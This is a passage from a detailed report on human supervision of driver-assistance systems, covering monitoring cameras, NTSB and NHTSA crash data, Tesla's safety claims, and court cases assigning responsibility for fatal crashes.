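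The system tracked the direction of the driver's gaze fairly accurately. It could not detect that he was looking at a phone in front of the windshield instead of through the windshield, because the phone was almost entirely outside the camera's view. A more precise eye tracker alone would not solve this. The system would also have to recognise the phone, the way the driver was holding it, or the pattern of eye movements that comes with reading.

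The test shows that a driver could read a phone in this position without getting an alert. It used one volunteer in a parked car, so it cannot show how often drivers do this.

Euro NCAP's current rules require a monitoring system to detect phone use, including when the driver holds the phone near the top of the wheel.

### What the IIHS rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has rated the safeguards in Level 2 systems since 2024. Its testers check how accurately a system tracks the driver's eyes and head, and whether it detects the driver holding a phone-sized object. They also try to defeat it, for instance by hanging a weight on the steering wheel.

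The NTSB said that the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems. For the IIHS, this must reflect weak competition, because in its first ratings, in March 2024, it graded 11 of 14 systems "poor", including BlueCruise, and only one "acceptable". The two organisations also disagreed about some cars, so a single overall grade isn't enough for a buyer to rely on.

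More useful questions for a supplier are how long a driver can look away before the first alert, how long the driver must look back at the road to reset the timer, and how the system counts repeated short looks. In the Mach-E, the first alert came after five seconds, a 0.2-second look at the road reset the timer, and the system did not count repeated short looks.

### Does stricter monitoring change what drivers do?

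Prompts reduce long looks away, at least at first. They did so in the Swedish test-track experiments, although many of those drivers still crashed.

Drivers also adapt to the prompts over time. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy described a study by the IIHS and MIT in which drivers learned the order of a system's warnings and found gaps in which to do other things. In that study, drivers of cars that required hands on the wheel received a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Warnings that frequent become routine, like the chimes that the driver in Williston answered by briefly touching the wheel.

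Even if drivers learn how long they can look away, a shorter limit reduces the danger, because a driver who exploits a three-second limit looks away for less time than one who exploits a five-second limit. A rule that counts repeated glances is also harder to evade than a simple timer, because the driver has to keep track of their glances over half a minute.

How the car steers may also affect how closely drivers pay attention. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when the system let them share the steering and held its lane less precisely. But this works only if their hands are on the wheel. In another study it cites, drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a manufacturer's newer system, which could steer longer without interruption, than with its older one.

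None of this research shows that stricter monitoring prevents crashes. The IIHS found that cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. However, it studied BMW and Nissan models from 2013 to 2019, which are too old to show whether modern driver-monitoring cameras prevent crashes.

### False alarms and privacy

A stricter camera will also interrupt some drivers who are supervising properly. Under Ford's zones, a glance through the side window at a merging truck counts as looking away from the road. Such a glance rarely triggers a warning with a five-second limit, but it will do so more often with a three-second one.

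Euro NCAP's count of repeated looks allows for ordinary mirror checks. A driver who looks away for one second in every three would reach 10 seconds in half a minute, but each two-second look at the road resets the count. In heavy traffic, looks at the road may be shorter, and a careful driver could then get an alert for checking the mirrors too often. The NTSB tested only whether the camera missed distraction, not how often it gave false alerts. An organiser should measure both missed distraction and false alerts, because drivers who get many false alerts may start to ignore the real ones.

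The other drawback is the loss of privacy. Drivers must agree to share data with Ford when they first activate BlueCruise, although owners can withdraw later without losing the feature. Ford receives records from a random sample of cars showing whether the driver's eyes are on the road and when the car gives an alert. Each car also stores a few seconds of gaze data and a photograph of the driver if it crashes or brakes suddenly with BlueCruise on. Ford says it aggregates the data and removes identities, but it can link records to an individual car for an investigation.

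The owner who gives consent may not be the driver the camera records. The car in the Philadelphia crash belonged to someone with the same surname as the driver, and the driver may never have seen the request for consent.

Without these records, investigators would have had only the San Antonio driver's word that he was paying attention. An employer can keep most of the records' value and intrude less on drivers by storing the times of alerts and short clips around them instead of continuous video. It should also tell drivers who can view the clips and how long it keeps them.

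### What the NTSB asked for, and what followed

The NTSB made six new recommendations in March 2026.

| Number | Addressed to | What the NTSB asked for |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering maximum speeds, driver engagement and which safety functions must stay on |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require cars to notify the manufacturer of crashes it must report |
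| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require cars to record the system's status, alerts and faults |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that counts repeated short looks away, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and keeps time off the road to a minimum |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same improvements to monitoring in its new vehicles |
| H-26-6 | Ford | In new vehicles, keep automatic emergency braking on during BlueCruise and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit |

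Recommendation H-26-4 replaces the NTSB's 2020 request that NHTSA and SAE International work together on a driver-monitoring standard. SAE never replied to the NTSB. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE had shown little interest but that NHTSA had enough expertise to write a standard alone, so a lack of technical knowledge is no longer a good reason for delay.

The NTSB also repeated an older recommendation that new cars detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving, which is more relevant to the Philadelphia crash than any rule about where drivers look. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to require such technology by November 2024. The department missed that deadline, and NHTSA's published schedule ran to November 2026 for the analysis of public comments alone.

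Ford told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that it would seriously consider the recommendations (Skores, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Ford's claim about defects is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the monitoring system behaved as Ford had designed it and the NTSB objected to the design. In letters of 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford and both government bodies to set out their plans within 90 days.

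The two recommendations to Ford cover only new vehicles. A recall could also change the cars already on the road, and NHTSA has been investigating whether one is needed. In 2025 it upgraded its inquiry, which covers BlueCruise in 2021 to 2024 models, to an engineering analysis, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes*. By then it had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports that did not involve a crash. Those totals include other Ford vehicles used for comparison, so they are not a count of BlueCruise failures.

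## Reading the crash counts

An investigation shows how supervision failed in a particular crash. To estimate how often it fails, people usually turn to crash counts. Most US counts come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. NHTSA uses the reports to look for safety defects, and they work fairly well for that. They are much weaker evidence of how well people supervise or whether supervised cars are safer than ordinary ones.

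### What companies must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash of one of its Level 2 cars on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended, and if at least one of these things happened:

- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for treatment;
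- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user";
- an airbag deployed.

The injured person or the airbag can be in any of the vehicles involved. The company has five days to report the crash after hearing of it, even if it heard through a news story or a lawsuit and has not checked the facts. Fines can reach $27,874 a day for each violation.

The 2025 amendment changed several requirements for Level 2 cars:

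| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Crash in which a vehicle is only towed away | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Deadline | One day for the most serious crashes, five for others | Five days |
| Two companies know of the same crash | Both report | One reports, unless the other knows something different |
| Updates | At set intervals | When the company learns something new |

Because of the first change, a fall in reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer.

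The Order runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect the data. NHTSA requested three more years of approval in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published in May, and kept the requirements as they were. It also plans to turn the Order into a regulation, but had not published a proposed rule by then.

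### "Engaged" does not mean "to blame"

The Order counts a crash if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A car at 70 mph covers about 940 metres in that time, so a driver could switch the system off, drive that far by hand, crash through their own mistake, and still appear in the data. The Order also treats a system as engaged if the driver tried to switch it on and it did not activate. Crashes caused by other drivers count too, such as when a drunk driver runs into the back of a car on Autopilot and someone goes to hospital.

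NHTSA keeps the 30-second window to allow for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether the system is on. The window makes sense for finding defects, because a shorter one might leave out a crash that began with a bad handover. But a report establishes only that the system was on, or that someone tried to switch it on, shortly before the crash. Someone has to examine the crash to find out whether the system made an error and whether the driver should have caught it.

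For Tesla crashes, the public usually can't easily tell a lapse in supervision from a crash that no supervisor could have prevented. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items in a crash report confidential, including the written account of the crash, and Tesla redacted all three in its Batavia filing. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla withheld the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while Ford, General Motors, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none. That account is the item most likely to describe what the driver did.

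### How many crashes and deaths?

According to the NTSB, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total. That implies roughly 2,900 reports from all companies. Lambert put Tesla's total at nearly 4,000 by September 2026.

If both figures are right, Tesla's reports rose from an average of 45 a month to nearly 200. Some of that rise may be real, since NHTSA now expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year from the whole industry. But the two totals may count different things. One crash can produce several versions of a report, and even for Ford, NTSB investigators found 35 reports in NHTSA's files when NHTSA's website listed 31.

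Death totals vary more because each source uses its own definition. The largest in the table comes from *Every Tesla Accident Resulting in Death*, on the privately run website Tesla Deaths. It includes cases where someone has only claimed that Autopilot was on.

| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigations described in earlier sections | Fatal crashes, including Tempe, in which the NTSB found that the supervisor was not paying attention | 7 deaths in 6 crashes |
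| NHTSA's Autopilot investigation | Deaths among the 211 crashes in its final analysis, from 2018 to August 2023 | 14 deaths in 13 crashes |
| Ford's Level 2 reports, July 2021 to December 2025 | Fatal crashes with the system engaged within 30 seconds | 3 crashes |
| Tesla Deaths, to October 2025 | Claimed and confirmed deaths with Autopilot on, in any country, whoever was at fault | 65 deaths, 2 of them with Full Self-Driving |

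These totals overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. Only the first is limited to crashes in which an investigator found a lapse in supervision, and it covers just the few crashes the NTSB chose to investigate.

We can't judge whether 65 deaths is a lot without knowing how far Teslas drove on Autopilot. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or 65 deaths in about 5.4 billion miles. If Teslas drove much further than that on Autopilot, 65 deaths would be low compared with the average for all roads, though perhaps not compared with motorways, which are safer than average.

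### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Tesla's share partly reflects how quickly it learns of crashes. Its cars send it data over a wireless link, known as telematics, which provided 83% of its reports. A company without such a link may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes the data, warns that a company with better telematics may report more crashes for this reason alone.

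Ford's cars also send data, but not whether an airbag has deployed, so the cars did not alert the company to the two fatal BlueCruise crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks afterward, when staff saw a post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterward, when the NTSB asked about it. The Philadelphia car had automatically called 911, but it did not notify Ford that BlueCruise was on. Telematics was the original source of at most two of Ford's 35 reports.

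Without that post and that inquiry, two fatal crashes might be missing from the data. Other companies' figures look incomplete too. Nine carmakers reported fewer than ten crashes each in four and a half years, although 54% of model-year 2023 cars from nine major manufacturers had lane centring, the steering half of a Level 2 system. The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

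Telematics was the source of about 74% of all reports, and Tesla filed 95% of those. Without those reports, Tesla would have about 415 and all other companies about 325, so Tesla's share would fall from 85% to about 56%. This rough estimate is probably too low, because Tesla would have heard of some of those crashes in other ways. Telematics therefore inflates Tesla's share considerably but does not explain all of it. As Lambert acknowledges, Tesla's customers probably also drive more miles with driver assistance on than any other company's.

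A low crash count is therefore not a good reason to choose a supplier. It is better to ask how the company would find out about a crash and how many of its past reports came from the cars themselves.

### Why fatal crashes can't give a failure rate

A silent failure kills someone only if the car makes a dangerous error and the supervisor misses it. If the supervisor catches the error, there is usually no crash to report. Someone who looked only at fatal crashes of this kind would find that the supervisor failed every time, even if supervisors had caught thousands of similar errors.

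In a simple model, the crash rate is the product of two numbers:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \text{dangerous errors per mile} \times \text{share of errors missed}$$

A crash count reveals only the product. The figures in this table are invented, and they assume that every missed error causes a crash.

| Invented case | Errors in 10 million miles | Caught | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one error per 10,000 miles, 1 in 1,000 missed | 1,000 | 999 | 1 |
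| B: one error per 100,000 miles, 1 in 50 missed | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| C: one error per 100,000 miles, 1 in 100 missed | 100 | 99 | 1 |

Better automation can lead to more crashes if supervisors relax. From case A to case B, the crash rate doubles from one every 10 million miles to one every 5 million, yet a company that tracked only its software's errors would report a tenfold improvement. Cases A and C have the same crash rate, so no one could tell them apart from the crash count alone, even though the supervisors in C miss ten times as large a share of the errors.

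Small crash counts make this worse. Over 10 million miles, a fleet in case A has a 26% chance of two or more crashes, and a fleet in case B has a 41% chance of one or none, so the more dangerous fleet could easily have the better record for a year.

Real crash data are messier than the model. A car that swerves on an empty road may do no harm, so even a missed error can go unrecorded.

A single crash can still show how supervision fails. The Philadelphia crash and the tests that followed showed that a working camera can classify a driver looking at a phone as attentive. That finding holds however many trips end safely, and it was enough to justify asking Ford to change its design.

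### Tesla's claim to be safer than human drivers

Tesla argues that the overall record favours supervised automation. Its finance chief reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Elon Musk showed a chart with the figure "85% less crashes". These figures don't match, since 85% fewer crashes would make the car about seven times safer. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal cited both claims in a letter asking NHTSA to examine them (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The letter relies heavily on a Reuters investigation.

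According to the letter, Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag deployed and Full Self-Driving was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. It compares these with federal data on all US crashes in which a vehicle was towed away.

The most serious problem is that the federal figure includes the many crashes in which a vehicle was towed but no airbag deployed, while Tesla leaves these milder crashes out of its own figure. If tow-away crashes were twice as common as airbag crashes (an invented ratio), a fleet of average safety would seem to have half as many crashes as average. The senators say federal data on airbag crashes exist, so Tesla could easily make a fairer comparison.

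They also object that Teslas are newer than the average American car. Newer cars of many makes have automatic emergency braking, which prevents crashes whether or not a Level 2 system is on. A better comparison would be with cars of the same age and similar safety equipment.

Another objection is that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that damage and poor mobile coverage may affect which events it captures. This could affect the count of deaths a lot, but probably has less effect on the much larger count of airbag crashes.

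I find the objection to the five-second period weaker. The senators prefer NHTSA's 30 seconds because a dangerous error can force a driver to take over just before a crash. But most such crashes would happen within five seconds of the takeover, and UN Regulation 171 also uses five seconds for reporting serious crashes. A 30-second period would include a few more of them, but also crashes that had nothing to do with the system.

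### Roads, drivers and the choice to switch on

Any comparison of this kind also has to allow for where people use the system. Suppose, again with invented figures, that supervised and ordinary driving are equally safe on every road, with one crash per 4 million miles on highways and one per million in towns. If 90% of supervised miles are on highways but only 40% of ordinary miles are, supervised driving will average one crash per 3.1 million miles and ordinary driving one per 1.4 million. Supervised driving will then have 54% fewer crashes per mile only because more of its miles are on highways. This problem is larger for a highway system such as basic Autopilot than for Full Self-Driving, which people also use in towns.

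The drivers' ages matter as well, because teenagers crash more often than middle-aged people and probably drive fewer new Teslas.

Comparing Teslas with the system on and off would control for the age of the cars and much of the difference between drivers. But drivers choose when to switch the system on. They may drive by hand in snow or through roadworks, in which case the hardest miles would count as driving with the system off.

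Several modest biases can multiply into a large one. An 85% reduction means that ordinary driving appears to have 6.7 times as many crashes. If the crash definition accounted for a factor of 2, road type for another factor of 2, and the age of cars and drivers together for a factor of 1.7, the combined factor would be 6.8 and the whole advantage would disappear. Nobody outside Tesla has the data to calculate the real factors, so the claim is unproven. But these objections do not show that Full Self-Driving is more dangerous than ordinary driving.

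Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its supervisor together. If the pair crashed less often than a driver alone, this could be because the supervisor caught most of the car's errors.

### What the IIHS found

The IIHS study mentioned earlier avoided some of these problems by comparing cars that had a Level 2 system with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features. According to the NTSB, the study also controlled for differences in headlights and visibility. It found no fewer crashes in the cars with Level 2 systems, and the IIHS concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

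This method doesn't require knowing whether the system was on when a car crashed. It also separates the effect of Level 2 from that of emergency braking, which has a well-established benefit.

The study's crash rates cover all driving, including miles with the system off. If a fifth of crashes would otherwise happen on miles driven with Level 2, and the system prevented a quarter of those, total crashes would fall by only 5%. A study could easily miss a change that small, whether it was a benefit or a harm. The study is good evidence against a large benefit from the older systems it covered, but it can't establish whether Full Self-Driving or BlueCruise has one.

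### What data would settle the question

The most obvious gap is mileage, because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive. The senators want NHTSA to require both, along with road types, operating conditions and the method behind any public safety claim. In 2017, the NTSB first asked for the number of miles driven with automation on. It closed that recommendation in 2026 because NHTSA had not acted, and did not repeat the request in its six new recommendations.

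NHTSA replies that the Order is an early-warning system, not a way to compare products, and that the agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. It also argues that reporting near misses would add to companies' work. That may be true, but it is a poor argument against collecting mileage, because a company that advertises its crash rate must already know how far its cars have driven.

Adjusting for mileage alone would not account for differences between roads and drivers, but an experiment could. A manufacturer releasing a new system could give it first to a randomly chosen group of owners, then compare all their crashes with all crashes among the owners still waiting for it. Random selection would tend to balance age, roads and driving habits between the two groups, and researchers would not need to decide whether the system was on at the time of a crash.

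Such an experiment would be feasible for a large manufacturer. If cars drive 12,000 miles a year and have one airbag crash per million miles, a one-year trial with about 30,000 cars in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% fall in those crashes. Detecting the same fall in deaths would take nearly 2.5 million cars in each group, so airbag crashes are a better measure for a trial of this size.

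The experiment would show whether supervised automation is safer overall, but not how well people supervise. To measure that, a company would need to count the errors that drivers caught as well as those they missed. It could have reviewers watch a random sample of drives, mark each dangerous error by the car, and record whether the driver responded in time. Tesla has at least some of the necessary video. Senator Markey's office cites former employees who labelled footage from customers' cars and described one car hitting a concrete wall and others nearly hitting children.

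## Deciding who is responsible for a lapse

Responsibility for a fatal lapse in supervision involves three questions: what caused the crash, who broke a legal duty, and who could best have prevented it. People usually merge these by asking whether the driver or the car was to blame. Different bodies answer the three questions under different rules, so they can name different parties without contradicting each other. The table gives the answers for the Uber crash in Tempe.

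| Question | Who decides | Answer for Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the crash? | NTSB | The operator's failure to watch the road; Uber's poor oversight contributed |
| Who broke a legal duty? | Prosecutors and courts | The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment; prosecutors did not charge Uber |
| Who could best have prevented it? | No official body | In the last six seconds, the operator; in the five months before, Uber |

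The last answer is my own reading of the evidence. It matters most to people who organise supervision, and it depends on how far back one looks.

### Tempe: a plea from the operator, no charge for Uber

The local prosecutors in Maricopa County had worked with Uber on a road-safety campaign, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 its chief prosecutor wrote that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She did not explain why in the letter, which she wrote eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's management.

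The case against the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury indicted her in 2020 for negligent homicide. That felony carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her offence is an "undesignated" felony, which a court can later reclassify as a misdemeanour.

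Prosecutors said Vasquez had been streaming a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at work messages on a company phone. She had instead told the NTSB that she was attending to the car's tablet. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide what she was looking at. If her lawyers were right, she was still not watching the road, but Uber's decision to have one person do two jobs would look worse.

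Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no court, criminal or civil, ruled on whether the company had broken a duty to her.

### Did the NTSB name the wrong cause?

Critics such as the psychologist Marc Green object that the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause while describing her loss of attention as predictable. If most people would eventually stop watching under those conditions, the conditions seem to explain the lapse better than the person does.

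The NTSB's defenders can reply that it did blame the conditions surrounding the crash. Its statement lists several contributing factors: Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and Vasquez's failure to watch the road was the last avoidable error before the crash.

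The NTSB has not been consistent. At Mountain View, it listed both the car's steering error and the driver's inattention in the probable cause. In Tempe, the software failed for more than four seconds to work out where a pedestrian was going, yet the NTSB named only the operator in the probable cause. I can't see a good reason for this difference, which matters because news reports often quote the probable cause and leave out the rest.

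The NTSB addressed its six recommendations to Uber, regulators and an association of state officials rather than to safety operators, which suggests that it had a different view of who could prevent the next crash.

### Customers in the criminal courts

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Los Angeles prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He was apparently the first driver in the United States to be prosecuted for a felony over a fatal crash involving a widely sold driver assistance system.

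A Tesla engineer testified that the car had sensed a hand on the wheel. The car's records showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights at the time, so the car could run the red light without a malfunction. Riad, who had faced more than seven years in prison, pleaded no contest in 2023 and received two years of probation. Because of his plea, no jury considered how much his reliance on Autopilot should count for or against him.

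Prosecutors have an easier task when the driver is drunk. Six months after the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania authorities charged the Ford's driver with offences including homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence, which carries at least three years in prison. They have to prove that she was unlawfully drunk and that her drunk driving caused the deaths, but not what a reasonable person would expect of a hands-free car. The NTSB's criticisms of Ford's camera and speed control are therefore of limited use to her defence, though they remain relevant to whether Ford could have prevented the crash.

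### Benavides v. Tesla: what happened at Key Largo

The fullest public examination of a manufacturer's share of responsibility followed a crash on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. On an unlit two-lane road, he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

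McGee never disputed that he had been distracted. "Oh my God, I wasn't looking," he told the emergency operator. The pretrial *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, records that he accepted he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, that would have given him about nine seconds to notice it and start braking hard.

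McGee's use of the accelerator complicates the case. Autopilot had limited the car to 45 mph on this road, and McGee was pressing the pedal to go faster. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake, but it kept steering. Its sensors detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake.

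McGee said he knew the car would not stop for signs but had expected it to stop for a parked car. He understood his duty when asked about it but relied on the car anyway, which is common in lapses of supervision.

The car's records of McGee's earlier driving were the most damaging evidence against Tesla. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he had ignored its warnings. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had received one strikeout, and one more chime would have brought another. Tesla had recorded all this but had not significantly restricted his use of the system.

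One of the plaintiffs' experts agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds, but Tesla was better placed to prevent it during the preceding three months, because it could have kept drivers locked out of Autopilot after a strikeout even if they shifted into Park.

### How the jury divided the fault

Tesla argued before the trial that McGee was the only cause. Judge Beth Bloom rejected this because under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, and a party can be one of them without being the main one. She let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla's warnings were adequate.

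In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury awarded $59 million in total to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla owes only its share of these sums, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

| Award | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
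| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| All awards | $329 million | $242.6 million |

McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

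The percentages are a jury's judgement about two very different kinds of failure, and they are less precise than they look. They don't mean that better monitoring would have prevented a third of such crashes.

### The arguments on appeal

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 would have prevented it. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

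Tesla then appealed to the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, with support from business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) attacks the three features that the plaintiffs said Autopilot should have had:

- a limit on which roads drivers could use it on;
- a camera to check that the driver was watching;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

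The Chamber argues that none of these features was standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that braking for objects beside the road would have caused dangerous false alarms. It adds that a company punished for leaving out a safety feature may not offer such features at all.

I find this persuasive about braking, because a car that brakes for every vehicle parked near a junction would be hazardous, and McGee's foot was on the accelerator. I find it less persuasive about the other two features. General Motors had sold a hands-free system with a driver-facing camera and a map of permitted roads since 2017. That year, after the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads and monitor drivers better. A longer lockout after a strikeout would not have needed new equipment.

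Tesla's best argument is that McGee might have dropped his phone and reached for it even without Autopilot, as drivers without automation do. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that they could not rule this out, and other drivers had run the same stop sign. But a person steering by hand has an immediate reason not to search the floor, because the car will start to drift. The jury could reasonably think that the crash would not have happened without Autopilot, though nobody can prove it.

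In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, says that the award has no legal basis and points out that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That division of fault doesn't settle whether Tesla should be punished, because a party can contribute less to a crash and still behave worse. A stronger objection is that Florida sets a very high bar for punishing manufacturers. Tesla's motion quotes the state's supreme court as requiring "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". It also cites a 2025 ruling by a Florida appeals court that rejected punitive damages in the case over the Delray Beach crash, on what Tesla calls materially identical evidence.

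The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. This would reduce the $200 million in punitive damages only if the court applies the limit to Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, since three times the full $129 million is $387 million.

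| Possible result | What Tesla would pay |
|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $243 million |
| Punitive damages limited to three times Tesla's share | About $170 million |
| Tesla's fallback request after the trial | About $46 million |
| No punitive damages | About $43 million |
| The court rules for Tesla on liability | Nothing |

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending. It was last updated on 9 July 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

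### Other verdicts and settlements

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that a jury in an earlier case cleared Tesla after a crash in which the driver had been drinking.

Since the Benavides verdict, Tesla has settled at least two cases before a jury decided them. One was over a Tesla using Full Self-Driving that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2023 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that this crash led to a federal defect investigation. The other was over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, writes that the settlement spared Tesla a trial over Elon Musk's marketing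 claims. Tesla had already settled with the Mountain View driver's family in 2024.

A settlement can compensate a family years sooner than a trial. But it leaves no finding about what the company did wrong, and documents that would help other companies avoid the same mistake may stay private. A settlement also isn't an admission of fault, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

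The lawsuit over the Katy crash could test how far the reasoning in Benavides extends. The dead woman's family has sued both Tesla and the driver, according to *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026). In both crashes the driver was pressing the accelerator, but McGee, the driver in Benavides, pressed it lightly and Autopilot kept steering, while the Katy driver pressed it all the way down. The family's case against Tesla looks weaker than the one in Benavides unless they can show that the car's design led him to do that.

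### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human, someone like Vasquez, can absorb the legal and moral blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

She argues, roughly, that automation spreads control over a system among its designers, managers, software and operators, but people still assign responsibility as if the person at the controls were in control. When something goes wrong, she says, investigators and the public therefore look first to the operator, even if earlier decisions by others left the operator little chance of preventing it.

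Elish's examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, an indicator light made an open valve appear closed. On Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Many accounts of both accidents focused on the operators' mistakes.

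Much of this applies to the Tempe crash. People other than Vasquez decided to remove the second operator, switch off Volvo's emergency braking and delay the software's own braking, and none of them was charged.

The idea fits the civil cases less well. The Benavides jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver admitted that he wasn't looking. Tesla has also paid to settle claims in which it could have blamed the driver. So drivers and operators seem to take most of the criminal blame, while companies bear much of the financial cost.

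### A duty someone chose to abandon

The strongest reply to Elish is that some supervisors still control what matters. Vasquez could choose where she looked, even though she had no control over how the software classified a pedestrian. She had accepted a paid job that was largely watching the road, her employer had told her not to use a phone, and she looked down for a third of the trip. A person who drives drunk has made an even clearer choice, before the automation came on. Calling such people victims of a badly designed system implies that they could not have acted otherwise, and it gives too little weight to the people they killed.

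I think this reply shows that these supervisors deserved blame, but not that the companies deserved none. A civil jury has to assign percentages of fault that add up to 100, but blame in general has no fixed total, and convicting an operator doesn't weaken the case against a manager who ignored the same risk.

The reply also doesn't cover people who try to supervise and fail. Most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track appeared to be looking at the road and had expected the car to act. If one of them had killed someone on a public road, a prosecutor might have seen only a driver who ignored an obvious obstacle. Elish's argument is strongest for such drivers, and gaze records could protect them by showing that they were watching.

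A trial organiser should decide how to treat both kinds of lapse before one occurs. An operator who hides a phone in the car should lose the job, but one who reports braking late should not, because managers who punish honest reports stop receiving them. Operators should also know before they accept the job that prosecutors may hold them personally responsible for a death.

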